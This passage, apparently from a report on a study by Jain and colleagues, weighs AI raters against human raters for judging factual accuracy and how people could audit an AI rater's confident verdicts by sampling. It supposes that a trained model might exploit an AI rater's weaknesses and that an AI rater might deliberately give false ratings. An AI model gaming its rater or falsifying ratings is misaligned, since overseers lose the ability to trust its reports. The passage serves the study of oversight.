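Jain and colleagues give three further reasons to keep people involved. A model trained to score well with an AI rater may learn to exploit weaknesses that a human rater may not share. Some questions are about what people want, so human answers partly define what is correct. An AI rater might also deliberately give false ratings. The study tested none of these arguments, and the one about human preferences does not apply to judging whether a sentence is factually accurate.

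Because some ratings may be false, people also need to review different cases. When the AI defers only its low-confidence cases, people never see its confident mistakes, which made up more than half of its errors in this study (about 125 of 236). To find them, a developer would also have to check some confident verdicts, for example a random sample.

Ordinary raters would do this job poorly. Based on the reported figures, the first group's majority vote was right on about 82% of the confident sentences, compared with 92% for the AI, so when the two disagreed, the people were usually wrong. Useful checks would need more reliable reviewers, such as experts with more time per sentence, and a developer could afford them for only a small sample.
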